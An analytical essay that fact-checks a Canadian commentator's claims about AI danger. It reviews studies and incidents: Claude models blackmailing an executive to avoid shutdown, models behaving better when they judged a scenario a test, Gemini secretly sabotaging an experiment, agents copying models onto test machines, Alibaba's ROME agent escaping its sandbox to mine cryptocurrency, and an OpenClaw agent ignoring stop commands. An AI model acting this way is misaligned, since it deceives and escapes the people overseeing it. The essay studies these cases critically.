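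"Backtracked" is fair for surveillance but misleading for weapons, which Angus mentions first. Angus also overstates Altman's admission. Altman wrote that he had been trying to calm things down and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", but Angus writes that Altman admitted the company *had been* opportunistic and sloppy. Altman did concede that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed, which matters most for Angus's account.

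OpenAI's Pentagon deal did cause an outcry. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store chart for the first time. Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'* quotes The Guardian on a "delete ChatGPT" campaign. OpenAI announced the deal on a Friday and the changes the following Monday, so the outcry very probably influenced them.

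Evidence from after July is mixed. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used records released after a lawsuit to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". This fits Angus's picture of a Pentagon impatient with safeguards, but an army also has innocent reasons to want few refusals. For example, a bomb-disposal team would get little use from a model that refuses every question about explosives.

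In September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon was retaliating against the company for its views on AI safety. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect that "overly constrained" models could shut down and cause military operations to fail. Angus omits this side of the dispute. The Pentagon can reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its product will support, and Amodei himself accepts that military decisions belong to the government.

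The ruling doesn't settle whether the June order was retaliation, because the court was judging the earlier designation. Angus attributes the suspicion to "some" and offers no evidence beyond the quarrel. The government had another reason for the order, the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported. It also lifted the order within three weeks, which makes retaliation seem less likely. The quarrel may still have made officials less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

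### What the access order meant for Canada

Angus calls the order "a shot across the bow" for countries such as Canada that had assumed Silicon Valley would develop and run their AI. He has a good point, because Washington cut Canadians off from a commercial product without warning and kept the right to do so again. A hospital or ministry that had built its work around Fable 5 would have had to find a replacement immediately.

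The Canadian government was already worried about relying on foreign technology. Prime Minister Mark Carney had announced a national AI strategy eight days before the order. National Post's *The federal government is getting into AI data centres* (2026) describes the strategy's plan for large data centres that would keep more Canadian data in the country. Nichols's *Q&A* (2026), published the day after Angus's essay, is an interview in which Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, explains why the country needs "sovereign" digital alternatives.

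Data centres alone wouldn't have solved the problem Angus describes. If a Canadian data centre runs an American company's model, Washington can still order the company to withdraw it. Canada would need a model of its own or an open-weight one that Washington couldn't recall. But relying on open weights means giving up control over misuse, which conflicts with the rest of his essay.

Angus also predicts that the order will "inevitably" set off a series of national AI races. He opens by blaming a race for the danger, so he presumably doesn't want Canada to enter one, but he seems equally unhappy with Canada depending on Silicon Valley. A country could avoid both by building or adapting modest models for its hospitals and tax offices without trying to create superhuman AI, but Angus doesn't discuss this option.

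### The policy he supports

Angus's clearest policy demand in the essay is that governments must establish clear guardrails "before it is too late", and he attributes even this to Amodei. In the words Angus quotes, Amodei compares AI companies that stay silent with cigarette and opioid companies that knew of dangers and "didn't talk about them". That is a slightly different argument, for making companies disclose what they know. A disclosure law would let companies build whatever they liked as long as they were honest about it, but Angus seems to want limits on what they build too.

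His other complaints suggest policies that he never states:

| What Angus objects to | A policy that would address it | Does he propose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The public has no protection from the AI race | Laws on which models companies may build or release | Only as a general call for guardrails |
| Companies may hide dangers they know about | A duty to publish safety tests and incidents | No |
| Many companies can't stop an AI agent that misbehaves | A required and tested way to shut agents down | No |
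| Public services use AI that gives false answers | Limits on official uses, with human checks | No |
| The military wants AI without firm limits | A law on autonomous weapons and surveillance | No |
| Canada relies on Silicon Valley | Canadian or open-weight models | No |

Angus names no law, treaty or agency. That is reasonable in a short essay meant to alarm people, but it makes his position hard to argue with, because nearly everyone favours guardrails of some kind. People disagree about which models a rule should cover, who should test them and what should happen when one fails. The access order also partly contradicts his claim that there are "no guardrails", because it showed that a government could get a frontier model switched off in an evening. Still, the government had no settled procedure, and it showed concern about foreign rivals but not about the public.

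### His later posts

Angus was somewhat more specific in September, when he wrote in *Peter Thiel Meets the Antichrist* (2026) that the people who signed the 2023 statement wanted "legislative guardrails". The statement doesn't mention legislation, so this is better evidence of what Angus wants than of what the signatories wanted. Most of the post attacks the investor Peter Thiel and his surveillance company, Palantir.

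The next post responded to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that people in the industry feared AI could kill everyone. *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (Canadian Press, 2026) reported that Solomon's government was following the situation closely. A week later, Angus's *THE ALARM BELLS ARE RINGING* (2026) accused Solomon of repeating old talking points and mocked the minister's promise of a regulator: "What, like the CRTC?" (The CRTC regulates Canadian broadcasting and telecommunications.) Angus instead wanted Canada to urgently call at the United Nations for global action on the AI industry and the countries leading the race, and he asked readers to write to Solomon.

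This is his most concrete proposal, and it follows from his view of Facebook in 2019. If no single country can regulate a company, countries have to act together. His fight with Facebook may also explain his scorn for regulators, since the privacy commissioner investigated his complaint but had to go to court to take it further.

But he still doesn't say what the UN should ask for, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. Angus himself reports that Trump was calling the alarm a "hoax". A call at the UN could still put pressure on both governments or bring other countries together. It wouldn't replace a regulator, because any treaty would need national bodies to inspect companies and enforce its rules, so Canada could sensibly pursue both a UN call and a national regulator.

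On 23 September, Solomon said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). That sounds more modest than the leadership Angus had asked for a week earlier.

Nobody appears to have published a reply to the July essay. Two readers commented below it, and neither disputed it. One hoped the authorities would act because the "greedy rich guys" behind AI would not. The other was relieved that a grandson studying programming was also good at woodwork.

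## Does the evidence in Angus's essay hold up?

Most of the alarming figures in Angus's essay come from real studies, and he usually quotes the numbers correctly. He is less careful in describing what the researchers measured. For example, he doesn't mention that the blackmail took place in a fictional company, or that two of the three systems he lists as copying themselves were copying a different model. His weakest figures concern OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and come from a company that sells protection against such agents.

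### Blackmail "96% of the time"

According to Angus, Claude threatened blackmail 96% of the time when researchers told it they would terminate the program. The number comes from a study Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers placed AI models in fictional companies, gave them access to company email and let them act on their own. In the best-known scenario, which VentureBeat describes, Claude learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair and that the company would shut Claude down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude then wrote to Johnson and threatened to send details of the affair to the board and others unless he cancelled the shutdown.

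The company was about to replace Claude Opus 4, the model that reached 96%, and the company's plans also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. Either pressure could lead to harmful behaviour by itself. In one variation, models resorted to blackmail even though the replacement model would have had the same goals. But the 96% was measured with both pressures present, whereas Angus implies that it shows the effect of a shutdown threat alone.

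Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also reached 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta reached 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reached 79%. So Angus is right to add, quoting the safety researcher Aengus Lynch, that the problem wasn't limited to Claude.

The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few options. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes them as saying they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". A real assistant could usually object or ask somebody else in the company. The 96% is how often Opus 4 chose blackmail when the main alternative was to accept its replacement, so it doesn't measure how often Claude blackmails people in general. When the study came out, the researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use. Lynch told VentureBeat that permission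 barriers largely stopped AI systems of the time from taking such actions, but Angus quotes only his warning.

The study still has value despite its artificial set-up. When the researchers explicitly ordered models not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. The lower figure is arguably more worrying, because a direct order still failed more than a third of the time. The researchers used no other safeguards, such as having a person or a second AI system check the model's messages. Co-author Benjamin Wright thought such checks could prevent the harm.

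They also had Claude judge whether its situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the cases it judged to be real and in 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. The gap suggests that models behave better when they think somebody is checking, so tests could make them look safer than they are. If Claude had just been playing along with an obvious piece of fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it recognised a test.

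The 96% was out of date for Claude by the time Angus wrote. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this test. That perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the report published with Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, Anthropic said the model had often remarked that it was in a test, so the company didn't trust the result to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

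Anthropic's training experiments give a better reason to think newer models have improved. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the company rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. It then got the same improvement from quite different material, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. A model that had only memorised the right answers to the test would have gained little from that material. Anthropic still admits that its checks can't rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

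Lynch has since looked for other failures in newer models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model works at an AI laboratory and objects to an experiment there. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the Claude models sabotaged it secretly, although Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted this one partly to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results do not show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

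Their results do contradict Angus's claim that the machines "no longer feel the need to hide their menace". Gemini hid what it had done until a colleague in the simulation asked direct questions. In the 2025 study, an older Claude model posed as an automated security system when it told the executive's wife about his affair. Hidden misbehaviour is also more dangerous than open misbehaviour, because people can respond to a threat they can see.

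Angus missed a real incident that would have supported his argument better than the 96% figure. Lynch and colleagues mention an OpenClaw agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack was less dramatic than blackmail over an affair, but it targeted a real person and nobody had set it up as a test.

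### Nuclear weapons in "95%" of war games

Angus cites *New Scientist* for his claim that AI "opted to press the nuke button" in 95% of war games. The study behind the claim is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

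On each turn, both sides declared what they intended to do, then chose an action that could differ from what they had declared. They chose at the same time, so each had to predict what the other would do. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option for his analysis, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but he showed the models only verbal descriptions.

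He counted an action as nuclear use if it scored at least 450, the level at which a side fires tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Threats, alerts and demonstrations did not count. By this measure, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%, so Angus's number is right.

The university's announcement makes this harder to see. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage in its headline for signalling, which covers threats and alerts. Further down, it describes nuclear use as "less common" than threats but also gives 95% for it. Both statements can be true because the 95% for use counts games in which at least one side used a nuclear weapon. The 21 games had 42 sides in total, and Payne's percentages for each model imply that 41 of them made nuclear signals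 and 32, about three-quarters, used a nuclear weapon.

"Press the nuke button" is a poor summary, though, because most readers will picture missiles destroying cities. Players reached all-out nuclear war only three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but the simulation raised its choice to all-out war. The simulation sometimes replaced nuclear actions with more extreme ones to imitate accidents and unauthorised launches. Threats of all-out war were much more common, and occurred in 76% of games.

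The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won outright. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a model trying to win still had good reason to go further than its opponent.

The rules can't be the whole explanation, because the models behaved quite differently under them. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, using nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and losing to both rivals. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. An evaluator who had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought GPT-5.2 much safer than it was.

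Payne also found that no model ever made even a small concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. This supports Angus's alarm better than the 95% figure does, because a leader who uses one tactical weapon and then looks for a way out is less dangerous than one who never gives ground.

The tournament had no human players, so it can't show how much more readily AI models use nuclear weapons than people would in the same game. Payne cites earlier work in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. But *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited. Models learn from what strategists have written about nuclear war, which may partly explain a pattern of limited nuclear strikes.

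In Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, Payne himself doubts that anybody is "turning over the keys to the nuclear silos to machines". He is more concerned about AI that advises human decision-makers. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) expects armed forces to use AI soon in combat decisions well below the nuclear level. An AI adviser that turns aggressive as a deadline approaches could do a lot of harm there, even without direct control of weapons.

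He acknowledges that his sample was small, and by July newer models had overtaken all three that he tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which appeared in August and cites his paper, extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Copying to other machines

Angus writes that advanced models have begun to transfer "their own files" to other computers and could reproduce there. He says these "evasive actions" succeeded 19% of the time for Alibaba's Qwen, 33% for GPT-5.4 and 81% for Claude Opus. The figures come from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, which measured how often an AI agent could break into a vulnerable machine on a test network and leave a working copy of an AI model running there.

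All three numbers appear in the study, but Angus has misunderstood what the models copied. Qwen is an open-weight model, and the Qwen agents did copy themselves. The larger of the two Qwen models that Palisade tested succeeded in 6 to 19% of attempts, and Angus cited the top of that range. He left out the smaller model, which reached 33%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, however, were copying Qwen. Their own weights stay on their developers' servers. To copy itself to somebody else's computer, Claude would first have to get its weights off Anthropic's servers, and the experiment didn't test that.

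"Evasive" is also wrong, because the models were doing a task they had been given, not trying to get away from anyone. In some runs the models refused, which they could do only if someone had asked them to do the task. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, a third-party table of the results, lists refusals in 46 of 82 runs for GPT-5.4 and 4 of 40 for Opus 4.6.

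The success rates seem to leave those refusals out. Opus 4.6's 81% matches 29 successes in the 36 runs in which it went ahead, but no whole number of successes in all 40 runs rounds to 81%. If Palisade calculated GPT-5.4's rate in the same way, the model succeeded 12 times, which is only about 15% of all its runs. For Opus 4.6, the rate over all runs would be about 73%. The rates without refusals are a better measure of what the models are capable of, while the rates over all runs better show how easily a stranger could get them to do it.

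The test conditions were easier than in most real networks. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results might look far less scary in a company with even medium monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, nevertheless believes we are close to the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

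Ladish is describing a future in which a model gets hold of its own weights and wants to spread, and the study shows neither. But the trend supports him. In the same table, the success rate rises from 6% for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, to 16% for Opus 4.5, from that November, and 81% for Opus 4.6, from three months later. Anthropic has also described experiments suggesting that small models may be able to copy themselves on household devices such as televisions and smart ovens within months.

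For now, the study is better evidence for the fear of hackers raised at the Beijing conference than for Angus's fear of escaping AI. A criminal can download an open-weight model and tell it to spread. The danger then comes from the person who gives the order, even if the model has no drive to survive.

### Alibaba's ROME agent

The essay's strongest evidence is probably the sentence about ROME, an experimental AI agent from a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Angus writes that ROME began mining cryptocurrency (doing heavy computation in return for digital money) and setting up covert network tunnels without the researchers' knowledge. Unlike the blackmail and the nuclear strikes, this happened when nobody was trying to provoke it.

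Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the behaviour emerged "without any explicit instruction" and outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent was supposed to work. ROME also opened a hidden connection from the system to an outside computer. A firewall at Alibaba's cloud service raised the alarm. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* quotes the researchers calling the alerts "severe and heterogeneous", with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

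The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that the team first took all this for an ordinary security breach and only later traced it to the model. So Angus is right that the researchers were unaware, at least at first. But he leaves out that, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), the alarms went off and ROME was stopped.

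The reports differ slightly on how far the mining got. Axios and Semafor call it an attempt, while The Block reports that ROME diverted processors from its own training to mining. "Began mining" is a fair description if The Block is right, and only a small exaggeration otherwise.

It is much less clear why ROME did it. Semafor connects the incident to an old worry among safety researchers that powerful AI systems will seek money and computing power whatever their final goal, because both are useful for almost anything. But ROME might also have started mining by trial and error, without a plan to make money, since a system that tries many commands will sometimes try bad ones. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, describes training in which the agent runs commands, sees the results and adjusts. The training material drew on about a million public collections of code, and some of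 those may well have contained mining software.

Under either explanation, the sandbox failed to contain the agent, which is a security problem. The account also comes from the developers, who had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing failure. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a far more serious case of agents getting out of a test environment.

### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is free software that connects an AI model to a person's email, files and other tools so it can act for them. Angus writes that Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, could not stop it from "targeting her computer" and deleting her emails in bulk. Fortune (2026) gives her title as director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", so part of her job is to keep AI systems doing what people intend. Her job made the story embarrassing and is probably why it spread.

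The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records that the agent was already connected to her inbox; it hadn't targeted her computer. She had been testing it for weeks on a less important inbox, where it behaved well, and had told it to confirm before acting. On her main inbox, it started deleting emails without asking and ignored the messages she sent from her phone telling it to stop. She ran to the computer it was running on and stopped it by shutting down its processes, which IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows from her screenshots. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

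The likely cause was mundane. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long session an agent summarises the earlier part to make room. Yue's main inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary apparently left out her instruction to ask first. She wasn't certain this was the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and might have missed one.

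The agent had lost an instruction and carried on with its task. None of this suggests that it was resisting her. But an instruction typed into a chat isn't a reliable safeguard if the software can lose it, so the incident does support a more modest version of Angus's point, that people are giving AI agents access to important things before they have a reliable way to stop the agents.

### One in five of 1.8 million OpenClaw agents

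Angus moves straight from Yue's inbox to the much bigger claim that people have deployed over 1.8 million OpenClaw "units", nearly one in five of them "in rogue and unpredictable ways". He then quotes Patrick Spencer of Kiteworks, a company that sells data security products. Kiteworks' *Meta's Rogue AI Crisis* puts the number of agents at 1.5 million, not 1.8 million, and the share that misbehaved at roughly 18%. Angus may have combined the two figures by mistake.

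Kiteworks doesn't explain where its figures come from. It refers to a "January 28 deployment" of 1.5 million agents, but doesn't say who deployed them, who watched them or how anyone decided that an agent had misbehaved. The 18% figure means very little because Kiteworks doesn't define "malicious or policy-violating" behaviour, which could cover anything from stealing passwords to posting an advertisement in the wrong place.

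The 1.5 million figure may come from Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to one another. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents less than a week after a developer told his OpenClaw agent to build it. If that is the source, "deployment" is the wrong word, because one person can register many accounts.

Another count makes 1.5 million separate installations in January very unlikely. In March, a man VentureBeat interviewed at a security conference ran a live search and found almost half a million copies of OpenClaw reachable over the internet. He recalled about 6,300 in the first week after its release. Such a search misses copies that aren't reachable from outside, but it would have to miss nearly all copies for the Kiteworks figure to describe separate installations.

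Angus also altered the sentence he quotes. Spencer's original describes agents acting outside their authorised scope "without anyone pulling the plug". Angus inserted "[knowing the code for]" before "pulling the plug". The brackets show that he added something, but the addition changes the meaning from nobody stopping the agents to nobody knowing how to stop them.

His next claim, that many companies have no kill switch, has somewhat better support. According to Kiteworks' own forecast report, 60% of organisations can't *quickly* terminate a misbehaving agent. Some of those organisations may still be able to stop an agent, only more slowly, and Kiteworks profits if its customers worry about this. The claim is still plausible, because Yue had trouble stopping her agent even though it was running on one computer in her home or office.

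### The early history of Claude and the 2023 statement

Angus writes that Anthropic created Claude in 2021. The company was founded that year but released Claude to the public in March 2023, so he has probably confused the company with its product. He also calls Amodei the "owner" of Claude.

The mistake about the date matters a little because Angus goes on to claim that "from the earliest days" Claude cheated instead of following instructions, and that when caught it cheated in more complex ways and tried to hide it. He names no study, version of Claude or year. Researchers have caught AI models cheating on tests many times, so something like this may well have happened, but readers can't check his account. "From the earliest days" also suggests that Claude has had this flaw from the start, and nothing in the essay supports that.

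Angus quotes the 2023 sentence on extinction risk word for word from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which also lists the people who signed it. He says the statement warned that "we are playing blindly with the future of humanity", but it didn't. It left open how likely the danger was and what anyone should do about it, which is partly why such a varied group could agree to sign.

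The list of signatories is also evidence against "Nobody seemed to notice". It includes US Congress member Ted Lieu, Taiwan's then digital minister Audrey Tang and a former president of Estonia. Several scientists at Chinese universities signed, and so did Andrew Barto, who went to the Beijing conference three years later. Angus could have made more of the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone and then continued racing to build it.

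### Verdicts on the main claims

| Angus's claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection | Supported | The developers reported it themselves, and alarms exposed it |
| Experts called extinction risk from AI a global priority in 2023 | Supported | The quotation is exact, though his paraphrase isn't |
| Claude made blackmail threats 96% of the time | Supported with a missing condition | One model in a fictional company with few options; later Claude models scored zero |
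| AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of war games | Supported with a missing condition | Mostly battlefield weapons; one deliberate choice of all-out war |
| Models copied AI systems to other machines at rates of 19%, 33% and 81% | Supported with a missing condition | An assigned task on vulnerable test machines |
| Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw | Supported with a missing condition | She couldn't from her phone, but did at her computer |
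| Many companies have no kill switch for agents | Supported with a missing condition | A vendor's figure for companies that can't stop agents *quickly* |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 moved "their own files" | Wrong | They copied Qwen |
| Anthropic created Claude in 2021 | Wrong | The company dates from 2021, and Claude's release from 2023 |
| Nearly one in five of 1.8 million OpenClaw agents went rogue | Wrong and untraceable | Kiteworks gives 1.5 million and names no source |
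| Claude cheated and covered its tracks "from the earliest days" | Untraceable | No study, version or date |

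## The call for the United States and China to cooperate

Most outlets that covered the Beijing conference reported the advice that the United States and China should cooperate on AI safety even while they compete. Casper defended it by pointing out that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to make nuclear war less likely even as they kept developing nuclear weapons. ETtoday gives the fullest account of his reasoning.

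The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated while they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other, so hostility alone need not stop the United States and China from reaching an agreement. But this precedent shows only that enemies can cooperate on some dangers. Whether AI is one of them depends on what Washington and Moscow agreed to do and why they kept doing it.

Lin Yun's proposal to start from a shared understanding of the risks is more practical. Kaduk also quotes him as saying that it is important to find areas where exchanging information would help.

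Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the first official talks under Trump to begin in much the same place. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes him as saying that the talks were unlikely to solve any major problem but might settle basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model. A shared definition matters because the two governments can't usefully promise to warn each other about frontier models if they mean different things by the term.

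Lin also wants countries to share information without exposing sensitive details, which is sometimes possible. For example, if an AI agent escapes its developer's test environment, the developer could tell foreign companies which gap the agent used and how the escape was detected, so that they could close the same gap. The developer could still keep its weights and training methods secret.

However, details of an unrepaired flaw in popular software would also show attackers how to exploit it. Safety test results reveal how capable a model is, which is one of the things a rival most wants to know. Lin's proposal is therefore much better suited to failures that a developer has already fixed than to a company's newest capabilities.

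### Two agreements from the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone people remember, because written messages gave each side time to translate accurately and think before answering. The operators encrypted the messages with random keys that each country delivered through its embassy. This method was already well known, so neither side had to reveal its secret codes, and in that small way the arrangement met Lin's condition.

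Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship, he told Soviet leaders that the aircraft leaving a US carrier were on their way to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its weapons, and to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, and to announce in advance any launch that would send a missile beyond their own territory in the other's direction.

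Neither agreement required either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Inspectors were unnecessary mainly because honesty was in each side's own interest. A government that has launched a missile by accident badly wants the other side to know that it was an accident. Operators also kept the direct line ready by exchanging test messages every hour, so neither side had to find out during a crisis whether it worked.

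Still, the agreements didn't guarantee that either side would use the hotline. Wright (2026), in *Nuclear Experts Offer China and US Solutions for AI Risks*, recounts how a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American warheads in September 1983. The 1971 agreement covered almost exactly this situation, but Moscow does not appear to have contacted Washington. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the warning, reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of weapons and reported it as a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

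A duty to communicate therefore did not remove the need for a sceptical person to assess a warning before anyone responded to it. Much of the diplomacy of late 2026 is about keeping such a person in that role.

### Whether AI could have an equivalent

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai have proposed something very similar for AI. Wright describes their "military hotline for AI", which officials could use to quickly report emergencies caused by AI errors or AI cyberattacks. Sisson also wants Trump and Xi to agree that only humans may decide to launch a cyberattack on the other country's critical infrastructure or the systems that control its nuclear weapons.

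The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues for keeping communication channels open because governments that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. For example, an American company's AI agent might escape a test and enter the network of a Chinese electricity company, whose engineers would see an intrusion from American computers. A quick call to explain the accident and describe how to recognise and remove the agent could calm the situation considerably.

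But the call would be less convincing than one about a missile. A missile flying from one country towards the other would be extraordinary, but the two governments break into each other's networks all the time, and a government that had ordered the intrusion would tell the same story. The technical details would probably be the most useful part of the message, because the other side could check them.

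A government would also have to know about the accident before it could warn anyone. Private companies run most AI agents, whereas American and Soviet commanders controlled their countries' warheads. When Alibaba's ROME agent set off security alarms, its developers first took them for an ordinary breach. Beijing couldn't have warned anybody about an AI incident until the developers recognised it as one. An incident line therefore needs domestic rules requiring companies to look for such events and report them quickly.

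Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, also objects that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute, and that a hotline helps only after something has gone wrong. She would rather give companies and researchers ways to exchange information directly. This is close to Lin's proposal and would involve the people who understand the failures best.

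Governments can also act before an accident, as they did when they promised to announce missile launches. A similar promise for AI might require notice before a company tests hacking agents on machines connected to the internet, though neither government seems to have proposed one.

Limits on AI development would be much harder to agree on than a duty to warn, because each side would want to check that the other was complying. The first Soviet-American limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied largely on satellites to count missile silos and monitor submarine construction at shipyards. The closest AI equivalent to a silo is a large data centre, which is hard to hide and uses an enormous amount of electricity. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips used in these data centres.

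But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a more dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A company can also copy a finished model onto a few drives, which nobody could do with a missile. Inspectors would have to test a model to find out what it can do, and both countries would worry that the inspectors might steal it.

Open-weight models largely avoid this last problem. American researchers can test Kimi K3 as thoroughly as they like, while Chinese researchers have no such access to the best American models. At least for models already released, Washington can check Chinese claims more easily than Beijing can check American ones.

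Nuclear accidents are also harder to conceal than AI accidents. Workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident. An AI agent that escaped its test environment but stayed inside its developer's network might leave no trace that anyone abroad could find.

Casper's comparison is therefore a good argument for warnings and shared definitions, which need little or no verification, but a much weaker one for an agreement to slow down.

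### Chips, copying and Amodei's plan

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. The Next Web's September article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* reports that three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three others of doing this on an "industrial scale". China called American accusations of AI theft groundless.

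These disputes make it harder to exchange even harmless information. If Chinese officials think the United States is trying to hold China back, they will see an American question about a dangerous Chinese model as an attempt to learn how far China's AI has advanced. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists chip controls, open-source models and China's access to American models among the issues the governments need to address to get their talks on the right path.

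During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years. The two superpowers still set up the direct line and signed the accidents agreement in that period, and the Soviet Union didn't make ending the embargo a condition for discussing accidental war. But this precedent only partly applies, because chips are more central to the present rivalry than those exports were to the nuclear one. The Soviet Union could build its own warheads and missiles, while Chinese AI companies still want American-designed chips.

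The dispute intensified on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

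The Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted three researchers who agreed. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, accused Amodei of wanting China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

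Xiang has a point. If both countries slow down but only China loses its chips, China has to accept staying behind, and no Soviet leader would have signed a missile treaty on those terms. Amodei's supporters could answer that American companies can slow down only if they have a comfortable lead. That argument may persuade the American government, but it gives China no reason to help.

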